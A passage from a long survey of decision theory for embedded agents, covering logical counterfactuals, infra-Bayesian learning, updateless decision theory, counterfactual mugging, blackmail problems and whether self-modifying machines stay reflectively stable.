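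*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* studies a version with formal proofs. The agent proves that taking one box leads to 0, and finds no proof that it leads to 1,000,000. The agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The post still describes the result as worrying, because the agent proves only the bad consequence.

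Learning from experience doesn't help. Let f be the share of rounds in which the opaque box is full. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so f is the same whether the agent randomly takes one box or both. The agent observes an average payoff of 1,000,000 × f for taking one box and 1,000,000 × f + 1,000 for taking both. It learns to take both, and f falls towards zero.

If the predictor could foresee exploration, the opaque box would be full whenever the agent was about to take one box, even at random. The agent would record 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and would learn to take one box. But such a predictor could mislead an agent that learns from exploration. In the blackmail problem, suppose the researcher can foresee the trading agent's random choices. When the agent gets a message, there is no scandal if it randomly chooses to pay, and there is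 one if it randomly chooses to refuse. The agent learns that paying costs 100 million and refusing costs 150 million, so it pays. Random choices are a fair test of an action's effects only if nothing else in the situation depends on what the choice will be.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* suggests making exploration predictable, so that even a weak predictor would forecast the random choice correctly. Its author later wrote that the article had major flaws. A simple way to make exploration predictable is to let an early, less informed stage of the market determine when to explore. But the agent uses a later stage's estimates, and that stage can also predict when exploration will happen. When the agent isn't exploring, that stage gives the other action almost no probability, so the conditional expectation is unreliable again. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors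 to predict counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent study what its simpler predecessors did and what various traders predicted.

One framework turns the difficulty into a test for candidate agents. The agent receives an accurate probability distribution, which covers its own behaviour, and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It must forecast what would follow from each action and, unless it explores, take the action with the best forecast. A good agent gets high utility and forecasts accurately for the action it takes. An agent that ignores the observation can use conditional probability for every action and does fairly well, but it misses whatever else it could have learned from the observation. An agent that uses the observation may learn that it won't explore, and some actions then have probability zero. The test checks only the forecast for the action taken,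 so it relies on exploration to catch errors in the other forecasts.

Critics of the framework see exploration as a hack. In their view, an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already uncertain about what it will do, and a good theory should need no other uncertainty. Exploration makes sense when early trials provide information for later ones, but that doesn't explain why a single decision should require a random action.

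### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* does without forced exploration. Demski thinks decision theorists have spent too long looking for the correct procedure for logical counterfactuals. He thinks they should let agents hold a wide range of beliefs about what would happen, and look for the rules those beliefs must obey to be rational. The inventors of probability theory took a similar approach, leaving probabilities largely to the individual and laying down a few rules of consistency. They would have made little progress if they had first tried to find the objectively correct probability of everything.

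In the most permissive version, the main rule is that if the agent believes action B would lead to A, and it takes B, then A must happen. The agent can test a belief about an action by taking the action. It always takes the action that looks best overall, which may be an experiment if the information is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. It won't press a button that it thinks might destroy the world, but it may also never correct a mistaken fear of a safe action. Demski expects that any proof that the agent learns well will have to assume that there are no traps (actions with irreversible bad consequences), or at least that the agent believes there are none.

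Demski rejects this version mainly because it leaves the agent open to his Dutch book. He also objects to how it learns in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the transparent box contains 1 dollar, the opaque box may contain 10 and the predictor is perfect. Most of the money in the agent's market backs the causal hypothesis, on which the chance of a full box equals the agent's probability of taking one box, whatever it does. A trader with less money backs the logical hypothesis, on which the forecast matches the choice. If the agent is equally likely to do either, the hypotheses give these values:

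| | Causal hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |
| Take both | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 1 |

The agent takes one box and gets 10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. But once the agent is known to have taken one box, the causal hypothesis also assigns 10 to that choice, and assigns 11 to taking both. The agent will never observe what taking both would have brought in that round, so the price for that outcome stays near 11, where the richer traders put it, and the trader who bet on 1 probably loses the money for good. A trader who bets on the better hypothesis can therefore go bankrupt despite having been right about everything that happened.

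According to Demski, Sam Eisenstat once defended this outcome. An agent could reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards it with 10 dollars only when it takes one box as an experiment. No experiment could refute this suspicion, so the agent would have no reason to change its mind.

Demski wants causal and conditional expectations to converge. To achieve this, the market could refund bets about actions the agent doesn't take, so that the logical hypothesis would lose nothing on the untaken action and win on the one taken. These couldn't be the usual conditional bets, though. The prices of those must follow any proof about what an action implies, which would bring back the failure at the troll's bridge. Demski hasn't worked out the rules for the new bets, but he thinks an agent with them would still need the chicken rule.

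### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The theories so far concern how an agent should evaluate actions it seldom takes. An embedded agent also faces a world too large for any of its hypotheses to describe in full. If every hypothesis is false, ordinary updating can make the agent very confident in one that leads to bad decisions. In a series of posts that began in 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian theory for agents whose hypotheses leave some questions open.

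Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses experiments in which people value a bet on an urn with known contents more than the same bet on an urn with unknown contents. Suppose a bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. An agent with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 0.5, so she will pay up to 50 dollars, as she would for an urn known to be half red. She could instead use a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. If the probabilities of red in the set range from 0.4 to 0.6, and she judges each bet by the worst of them, she will pay up to 40 dollars for a bet on either colour.

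The general rule is to choose the action a for which the lowest expected utility is highest:

a* = argmaxₐ min_{P in K} E_P[U | a]

Here K is the set of distributions the agent considers possible, and E_P[U | a] is the expected utility of action a under P. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that are even less complete. For each situation, such a hypothesis specifies a recommended action and a minimum for what it will yield on average, counting both the reward and the situation it leads to, but predicts nothing about other actions. An agent could learn that this minimum holds without learning how the rest of the world works.

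Worst-case choice can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a fair coin will land heads or tails, and after heads the agent must choose X or Y. Two hypotheses give these utilities:

| | Heads, then X | Heads, then Y | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second hypothesis | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Before the toss, a plan to choose X is worth 2 under the first hypothesis and 1.5 under the second, so its worst case is 1.5. A plan to choose Y is worth 3 and 0.5, so its worst case is 0.5. The agent therefore plans to choose X. But if the coin lands heads and she forgets about tails, the worst case is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so she switches to Y.

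Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what each hypothesis implied about the possibility that didn't occur. Aryal and colleagues describe a hypothesis as a probability distribution with a scale λ and an offset b, which values a plan at λ times its expected utility plus b. After heads, the agent adds the tails part of the original calculation to b, which is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the first hypothesis and 0 for the second. X still has a worst case of 1.5 and Y one of 0.5, so she keeps to her plan. A final rescaling doesn't change the order of X and Y. If there is only one such hypothesis, the method reduces to ordinary updating.

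### Newcomb's problem in infra-Bayesian form

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts "one box" with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). Taking one box for certain earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 10 × (1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better if the accuracy is above 55%. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

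They say that the agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas EDT fails to model the causal structure. But the programmers supplied the payoffs, the accuracy and the formula that links the forecast to the policy, so the agent had nothing to learn. Any agent that maximised expected utility over policies with that formula would have made the same choices. The experiment shows that the framework can represent the problem, but not how an agent would discover that the forecast depends on its policy.

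Another encoding, which doesn't make the forecast a function of the policy, relies more on the worst-case rule. The agent considers both forecasts possible and attaches no probabilities to them. If her action contradicts the forecast, the hypothesis assigns an infinite reward. With the original boxes and a perfect predictor, taking one box yields 1,000,000 if the forecast was "one box" and infinity if it was "both". Taking both yields infinity if the forecast was "one box" and 1,000 if it was "both". The worst cases are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, so she takes one box. The infinite reward makes the agent ignore the impossible combinations of action and forecast that critics object to in CDT's calculation, but someone still has to specify which combinations are impossible.

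Kosoy has claimed that agents of this general kind automatically solve all Newcomblike problems and are in effect a rigorous version of UDT. She argues that an agent must be able to learn its beliefs, since otherwise it could not have come to hold them. People usually describe Newcomb's problem from the viewpoint of an outsider who already knows that the predictor is accurate. Kosoy instead asks what an agent that assumes it is free to choose would come to believe about its choices in such a world. For example, if a predictor learns from past choices, the agent can discover that taking one box now makes the predictor more likely to fill the box later. But if the agent cares little about the distant future and rarely meets the predictor, it may still prefer the extra money today.

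The proofs cover fewer cases than the claim. In the discussion below *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, one of the theory's developers says that an agent can learn if there are no traps. In a simple case, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about episodes that don't affect one another. It can try out the hypotheses like levers on a slot machine and keep the one that gives the highest reward. The developer accepts in the same reply that the general conditions for learning need more work. Demski adds that an agent using the theory settles on the single most useful hypothesis, while a logical inductor learns every pattern that applies. He also doubts that the theory explains how an agent that reasons logically could cross the troll's bridge.

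Caution has a price too. Aryal and colleagues tested agents with two levers, one of which paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better lever sometimes cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world, and the median totals were:

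| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's initial probability of risk | Bayesian agent's regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the risk, but no better than a well-informed one, and it lost about a hundred times as much in worlds that were mostly safe. In another test, two levers paid out with probabilities that could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second lever, and would have done so no matter how often the first one paid more. This caution is sensible if an opponent controls the levers but unnecessary if nobody does.

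The software handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, in which one choice doesn't affect the next. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation larger problems need.

### Learning without a measure of regret

Researchers often judge a learning agent by whether its average regret per round falls to zero. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) shows that this standard can fail in Newcomblike problems. Suppose action 1 pays 10 dollars times the agent's probability of choosing it, and action 2 always pays the same amount as action 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 gets nothing, although it would get 10 dollars a round if it always chose action 1. Its regret is still zero, because its probability of choosing action 1 is zero and so action 1 would also have paid nothing in each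 round.

The standard fails because regret compares what the agent got with what it would have got from a different action, holding the agent's probabilities fixed. That comparison relies on a causal decision hypothetical, so the definition of regret already uses one reading of the arrow. A proof that an agent has low regret therefore can't establish which reading is right.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer propose a theory of rational choice for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. Ordinary theories assume that agents can, which leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. In their theory, each hypothesis pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. A rational agent must keep testing any hypothesis whose promised reward is higher than the reward the agent expects to get, and must follow those that yield the promised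 reward when tested. The agent compares promised rewards with rewards it has received, so it doesn't need to estimate what reward an untaken action would have brought.

In the example, one hypothesis might recommend action 1 and predict a payment of 10 dollars. If the agent is certain to choose action 1 whenever it tests this hypothesis, and the payment is based on that certainty, it gets the 10 dollars and learns to choose action 1. But if the payment depends on a forecast by someone who can't tell when the agent is testing the hypothesis, the agent gets less than 10 dollars and gives up the better policy, just as exploration misleads the agent that can simulate its predictor.

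## Whether to evaluate single actions or whole policies

Even with a definition of the decision hypothetical, we would still have to choose whether to apply it to actions or policies. The usual formula scores an action using the agent's probabilities after she has updated on her observations. She could instead use the probabilities she had before observing anything to score a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make.

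Let x be what she has observed. The version for actions is

a* = argmaxₐ Σ P(a ↪ o | x) · U(o)

and the version for policies is

π* = argmax_π Σ P(π ↪ o) · U(o)

where π ↪ o means "if the agent followed policy π, outcome o would follow". In the policy version, the agent finds the best policy π* without using x, then takes the action π*(x) that this policy assigns to what she has seen. Theories of this kind are "updateless", because the agent doesn't update her probabilities before she compares her options.

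The two versions usually give the same action. Suppose the policy doesn't affect how probable each observation is, and what happens after an observation depends only on the action the policy assigns to it. The expected utility of a policy is then

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · EU(π(x) | x)

Each term contains a single action, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, as the action version does. This no longer works if somebody predicts or infers what she would have done after a different observation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy is then better, because "update, then take the best action" is itself one of the available policies. The best policy must be at least as good as that one, on average over everything the agent thought possible at the start. People disagree about whether this is the right average.

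### Changing only half of the formula

The policy version differs from the action version in two ways, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that an agent needs both differences to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why. The predictor is now right 99% of the time, and she fills the large box if she forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that finds the large box empty takes the 1,000 from the other box.

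| Response to a full box | Value before looking | Value after seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 1,001,000 |

If the agent compares policies only after she has updated on the full box, she uses the right-hand column and takes both. If she keeps her original probabilities but compares single actions, she can't adapt to what she sees. For example, she could only compare always carrying an umbrella with never carrying one. The best policy here is to take one box if both are full and take both if the large one is empty. A comment below Demski's *Coherent Care* also recommends this policy.

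Choosing policies instead of single actions doesn't settle what the arrow means. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, and an agent who reads the arrow causally still defects.

### The card game

Demski and Garrabrant give an example with no supernatural predictor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. They play once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

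If Alice never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only Low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is High. Her four policies have these costs, in cents:

| Policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reveal only Low | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Reveal only High | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Reveal both | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Now suppose Alice looks at her card and it is Low. Showing it costs her nothing, which is the best possible result, and hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob expects her to hide both cards. So if she updates on the card, she shows it. The evidential and causal readings of the arrow give the same answer here, since Bob will be certain of a card he can see. But if Alice reasons this way whenever her card is Low, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High. Before the deal, she would have preferred to commit to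 hiding both.

The table also shows a weakness in FDT's formula, which changes the output of the agent's procedure for only one observation at a time. If Alice expects to reveal both cards, changing her response to either card alone leaves the average loss at 50 cents. She has to change both to reduce it to 25. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

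People face similar choices when they keep secrets. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that someone who doesn't know a secret may still refuse to say whether she does, even if refusing is socially awkward. If she refused only when she knew one, her refusal would reveal that she knew one. Poker players also have to play weak and strong hands in ways that don't reveal which they hold.

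### Counterfactual mugging

Demski and Garrabrant describe the card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a problem that Nesov published in 2009. In one version, an honest stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails and he predicts that she would have paid after heads, he gives her $1,000. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 450 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying only costs 100 dollars. Alice's Low card corresponds to heads. Hiding it costs her 25 cents, but a policy of hiding it saves her 75 cents when the card is High. Her average gain is 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × 75 = 25 cents, the difference between the two averages in the table.

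An agent who updates on heads gives the tails case no weight, so she refuses to pay. An updateless agent still weights the tails case by its original probability, so she pays. Infra-Bayesian updating can have a similar effect.

### Mechanical blackmail

The stakes are larger in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent 1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program to publish it, and once the program is running, only a payment of 1,000 from the agent can stop it. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

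Once the agent has the letter, it can lose 1,000 by paying or 1,000,000 by refusing. Both EDT and CDT agents pay because, unlike in the evidential blackmail problem, paying prevents the damage.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent with a policy of paying always loses 1,000, and one with a policy of refusing never gets the letter. If the blackmailer instead has a probability ε of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs ε × 1,000,000 on average, so it is the better policy when ε is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs 900 on average, and their agent refuses. They also write that the agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only 110. This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing costs 1,100.

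In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a researcher demands 100 million dollars and the damage to the agent is 150 million. Refusing is the better policy unless the researcher is wrong about refusers more than two thirds of the time, a threshold equal to the payment divided by the damage. They note that an updateless version of CDT also refuses in this problem, since the choice of policy can affect a later prediction.

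### Accepting a known loss

The main objection to updateless theories is that the agent knowingly accepts a loss in the situation she is actually in. Once the coin has landed heads, the 1,000 dollars won't be paid, yet she hands over 100 for the sake of something that didn't happen. If the blackmailer has made a rare mistake and sent the letter anyway, the agent chooses to lose 1,000,000 rather than 1,000, even though refusing can't stop a letter that has already arrived. MacAskill's bomb example has the same structure, with a worse outcome.

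Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent acts as if she can't tell whether the threat is real or only part of the blackmailer's prediction. If the blackmailer predicts by running a copy of her with the same experiences, even an agent who updates has some reason to refuse, because she may be that copy. But Bob only reasons about Alice. She can be sure she is the real Alice with a real Low card, so the possibility of being a copy gives her no reason to hide it.

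A more general reply is that, before the toss or the letter, EDT and CDT agents would themselves pay for a way to bind their later choices. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, although it recommends paying once an agent is already being blackmailed. An updateless agent gets the benefit of commitment without paying for a binding device. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT keep their properties over time.

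The critic can accept that commitment is valuable and still reject the conclusion. It may be worth locking the biscuit cupboard, but it doesn't follow that someone who finds it open should act as if it were locked. The reply works only if the agent's earlier point of view should override her later one.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* supports that claim by comparing the change of mind to inconsistent preferences over time. Some people find 100 dollars in a week as attractive as 200 in two weeks, but clearly prefer the 200 if both dates are a year further away. The comparison is imperfect because the agent in counterfactual mugging only learns how the coin landed and never changes how much she values money. In a theory philosophers call sophisticated choice, an agent predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She expects to refuse after heads, so she never makes a plan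 to pay that she would later break. She would still welcome a way to bind herself to paying, but she isn't inconsistent in the ordinary sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it seems odd to refuse to pay with the letter in hand, but they deny that their agents are deluded about what they control. They argue that in a deterministic world, a CDT agent also imagines actions she isn't going to take, so an FDT agent is no more deluded when she imagines different outputs of her procedure. This answers the charge of delusion well, but the critic of the blackmail case can grant that the agent understands her situation perfectly and still object to her refusal to pay.

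### A prior that covers everything

The policy formula is hard to use, even for people who accept it. An agent who makes twenty yes-or-no observations could see any of about a million sequences. If she chooses between two actions after each complete sequence, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits. A clever algorithm might avoid checking them one by one, but she would still need a prior that contains every possibility that will matter. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent can't have such a prior. She has to think of new possibilities as she goes, so she doesn't know enough at the start to make all her decisions.

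An updateless agent can still learn, since her policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. But she never revises the weight she gives each possibility when she compares policies, so if the original weights were poor, she keeps choosing by them.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) opens with a counterfactual mugging repeated on a single coin toss. A stranger returns every day to ask for 100 dollars, each time saying that he would have paid another 1,000 dollars if that same toss had landed tails. Each payment has an expected value of 450 dollars under the original probabilities, so the updateless agent keeps paying. After 100 days she has lost 10,000 dollars, even though she knew all along that the coin had landed heads.

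### Ignoring a logical fact

The stranger could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose he asks for 100 dollars if the trillionth digit of π is even, and if it is odd, he pays 1,000 dollars to anyone who would have paid had it been even. Before calculating the digit, an agent might think both cases equally likely and want to commit to paying. After calculating that it is even, she can carry out that policy only by ignoring what she has learned.

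The agent can ignore the coin by using her original distribution P, which gives both results a probability of 0.5, instead of P conditional on heads. But an ideal Bayesian prior already gives every mathematical truth probability 1, so there is no earlier distribution in which the digit could be odd. A limited reasoner can be uncertain about the digit, but she can't restore that uncertainty just by deleting the answer, because the answer still follows from the rules of arithmetic she uses for everything else.

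She could go back to her beliefs from before the calculation, but she would also lose whatever else she had worked out since, including results she may need for comparing policies. Comparing policies is itself a calculation, so she has to learn some logical facts before she can choose a policy. She needs a rule for which facts to use and which to ignore. Finding such a rule is known as the problem of logical updatelessness, and it has no generally accepted solution.

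*Two Major Obstacles* explains that logical induction provides no prior to go back to, because a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from conditioning a fixed prior. It describes a repeated problem in which an agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know. The agent chooses between taking 5 dollars and taking 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100 dollars, provided the predictor expects that the agent would take the 5 if the bit were 0.

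The best policy is to take the 10 dollars when the bit is 1 and the 5 when it is 0, which yields 110 dollars in the first case and 5 in the second, an average of 57.50. Judged one action at a time, however, taking the 10 is better in both cases. When the bit is 0, no reward is at stake, and when it is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would do if the bit were 0. A logical inductor that learns from experience takes the 10 almost every time and gets only 10 dollars. This failure has a different cause from the one in the earlier Newcomblike examples, because this predictor can foresee when the agent will explore.

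One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent then never has a reason to avoid thinking, and she still hides her Low card. She refuses to pay the stranger who uses π, but supporters of the compromise accept this as a rare loss. The line between calculation and observation is not always clear. Someone who reads a digit of π from a calculator's display makes an observation and learns a logical fact at the same time.

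### Commitment races

Choosing policies also leaves much unsolved when several agents predict one another. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 5. If only one swerves, she gets 0 and the other gets 10. If neither does, each gets −30. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 from going straight and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from swerving. If both have this prior and therefore commit to going straight, they crash.

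Each driver could instead wait to learn what the other has decided, and swerve if necessary. But a driver who is known to do this invites the other to commit first. Both then have a reason to commit before thinking much about the situation, which is why people call this a commitment race. Each driver has to weigh the advantage of not reacting to information against the advantage of knowing more.

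As defenders point out, an updateless agent has no need to fear information, because she can decide in advance how to respond to it. But she still has to decide which information her actions should depend on. If she lets them depend on the other driver's commitment, the other driver can exploit her, and if she doesn't, she may crash. Her prior determines which risk looks worse. Two agents with different priors may both follow the policy formula and still choose policies that go badly together, because the formula gives them no way to coordinate.

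### Changing some of the probabilities

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of proposals, developed in posts from 2023 to 2025, that let an agent revise her probabilities in some ways without fully updating on the evidence. For example, suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging had never considered that the stranger might be a fraud who would not pay after tails. She now gives this possibility a probability of 0.95. A policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = −25 dollars, so she refuses. She has corrected her prior about the stranger, but she still assigns equal probability to heads and tails.

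This avoids limiting the agent permanently to the possibilities she thought of first. But she has to distinguish corrections to her prior from ordinary evidence about which case she is in, because if she treats every discovery as a correction, she will be updating on everything again.

Demski's *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025, offers a definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of policy as a bargain between them. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on the policy π₀ of updating in the ordinary way. The gain for a hypothesis h is how much better a policy does than π₀ according to h, and the agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains:

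π* = argmax_π Πₕ [EUₕ(π) − EUₕ(π₀)]

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and the fallback is worth 10 according to each. Policy X is worth 100 according to one and 9 according to the other, while policy Y is worth 20 according to both. Ordinary UDT selects X because its average is 54.5, compared with 20 for Y. But X is worse than the fallback according to the second hypothesis, so it is not an acceptable bargain. Y is better than the fallback by 10 according to both hypotheses, so the agent chooses Y. The rule limits how much the agent can sacrifice under one hypothesis for the sake of another.

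The result can depend on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying the stranger makes the agent worse off under "heads", so she refuses. If a single hypothesis says that the coin is fair, paying gains her 450 dollars on average, so she pays.

Demski wanted to combine updatelessness with a machine's need to learn what people value. He treats uncertainty about values as uncertainty about the right prior, and says that his rule still satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He acknowledges a flaw that arises when two hypotheses are completely opposed, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. No acceptable policy then gives both a positive gain, so the product is zero even for a policy that greatly benefits a third hypothesis and harms none, and the rule can't rank that policy above the fallback.

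### Policies as commitments

Treating FDT and UDT as theories of commitment means giving up the claim that paying the stranger is the rational act after heads. On this reading, the action formula gives the best act for an agent who is free to choose, and the policy formula gives what she should have bound herself to do. An agent who sees the value of such commitments could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. She would then refuse to pay the blackmailer because she is bound to, even though she agrees that paying would be better for her at that point.

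This makes the recommendations easier to accept and explains why the two sides can agree about every number in counterfactual mugging and still disagree about what to do. It depends on whether an agent can bind herself just by deciding to. People do sometimes keep a resolution after they have stopped wanting to, but whether anyone could keep one that meant losing a million dollars or her life is a psychological question.

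The reading still needs a definition of the arrow, since the agent has to know what would have happened if she had made a different commitment. She also has to choose the time from which to judge her commitment. If she makes a general commitment today and judges it by today's probabilities, it covers coins the stranger has yet to toss, but it gives her no reason to pay him over a digit of π she calculated yesterday.

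## Why the choice of formalisation affects outcomes

A program that can edit its own code can bind itself more reliably than a person can by making a resolution. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable machine started with a poor reading of the arrow would change its decision theory, but not to a satisfactory one. If they are right, designers cannot avoid choosing a reading by relying on the machine to notice that it is losing and replace a poor one.

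### The optimization target

Their example has four steps:

1. An agent may rewrite its own code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and the copy may each rewrite their own code.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

Suppose the agent follows CDT. Any change it makes at step 1 will also be in the copy, because the copying comes later. If it leaves its code alone, both programs will defect and it will get 1. It therefore rewrites itself to cooperate, so that both will cooperate and it will get 2.

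Suppose the agent had no chance to do this and is still a CDT agent at step 3. The copy is now a separate machine, so changing one doesn't cause a change in the other. Defecting therefore looks better by 1 whatever the copy does, as in the earlier game between identical programs, and the agent chooses not to rewrite itself. The copy makes the same choice, and each gets 1.

The agent has the same preferences and maximises expected utility at both step 1 and step 3, but its hypotheticals hold more fixed at step 3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing hypotheticals. A utility function alone doesn't determine what an agent will pursue, and under CDT the optimization target changes over time even if the utility function stays the same.

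CDT therefore lacks reflective stability, which a decision theory has if an agent following it would not choose to replace it with another. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the two steps are different problems. Rewriting the code changes both machines at step 1 but only one at step 3, so CDT can consistently give different answers. This is a fair defence of CDT as an account of rational choice, but it doesn't help a designer, who has to predict what the machine will do to itself and can't learn that from its preferences.

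### What a causal agent turns itself into

At any time t, the best rewrite by a CDT agent's standards is a program that always does what would have been best according to causal hypotheticals constructed at t. The program keeps using those hypotheticals, so its standard for judging actions stops drifting.

Suppose an agent rewrites itself in this way on Tuesday. If Newcomb's predictor examines it on Wednesday, the agent takes one box and finds the million, because the rewrite affected what the predictor saw. If the predictor examined it on Monday, the agent takes both boxes and finds 1,000 dollars, even if it meets the boxes ten years later, because the rewrite could not have affected Monday's examination. The new program therefore does better than CDT only in Newcomblike problems that begin after the rewrite.

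This defect may remain important over the years, because anyone who has the agent's original code can use it to set up a problem that began before the rewrite.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's example of this is retro blackmail, a variant of their earlier blackmail problem. In both, a researcher demands 100 million dollars to disable a virus that would cost the agent 150 million, and she releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay. In retro blackmail, she predicts this from the agent's original source code. After she gets the code, but before she decides, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands.

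If the original code is that of an agent that would install the patch, the researcher can deduce this and won't release the virus. The agent should clearly install it. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on a simulated version of itself, and that its own choice has no effect on what the simulated version does. It sees these results, in millions of dollars:

| | Simulated version installs the patch | Simulated version declines |
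|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent declines | 0 | −100 |

If the simulated version declines, the researcher expects payment and releases the virus, and an agent with the patch then loses $50 million more than one without it. If r is the probability that the simulated version declines, installing the patch costs the agent r × $50 million on average and gains it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein note that r can be 1 without contradiction. The agent would then pay $49 million to prevent someone from installing the patch. The simulated version reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $149 million, whereas an agent that accepted the patch would have lost nothing.

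Rewriting itself earlier would not help a CDT agent. Even on its first day, the agent's choice has no causal effect on what a simulation of its original code will do, so any program it would choose to become still pays the researcher.

An updateless version of CDT, which chooses policies instead of actions, refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays here, because its choice of policy doesn't cause the simulated version to choose the same one. Proof-based UDT refuses because it starts with the best outcome, losing nothing, and finds a proof that refusing leads to it. The proof exists because the simulation runs the same program as the agent.

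The example assumes a researcher who can predict perfectly whether a complex machine would modify itself. Copying a program is easy, but predicting its behaviour this well may be very hard. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a more ordinary case, in which an agent is in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers wrote the code before the agent had any chance to change itself, the agent may never be able to correct its behaviour towards them by its own standards.

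### Leaving the question to the machine

Paul Christiano thinks that designers may still be able to delegate the question, if they ask the machine for something different. His proposal, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, starts from a definition of utility that doesn't require people to know their own preferences in detail. U(w) is how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The machine should then choose the action a for which

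E[U(w) | do(a)]

is highest. This formula still contains the undefined do(a). Christiano replaces it with

E[U′(a)]

where U′(a) is how good the person would judge the action a to be, after the same kind of reflection. The machine doesn't have to suppose that it takes the action. It only has to forecast a judgement about it, and the person who reflects can work out which decision theory is right along the way.

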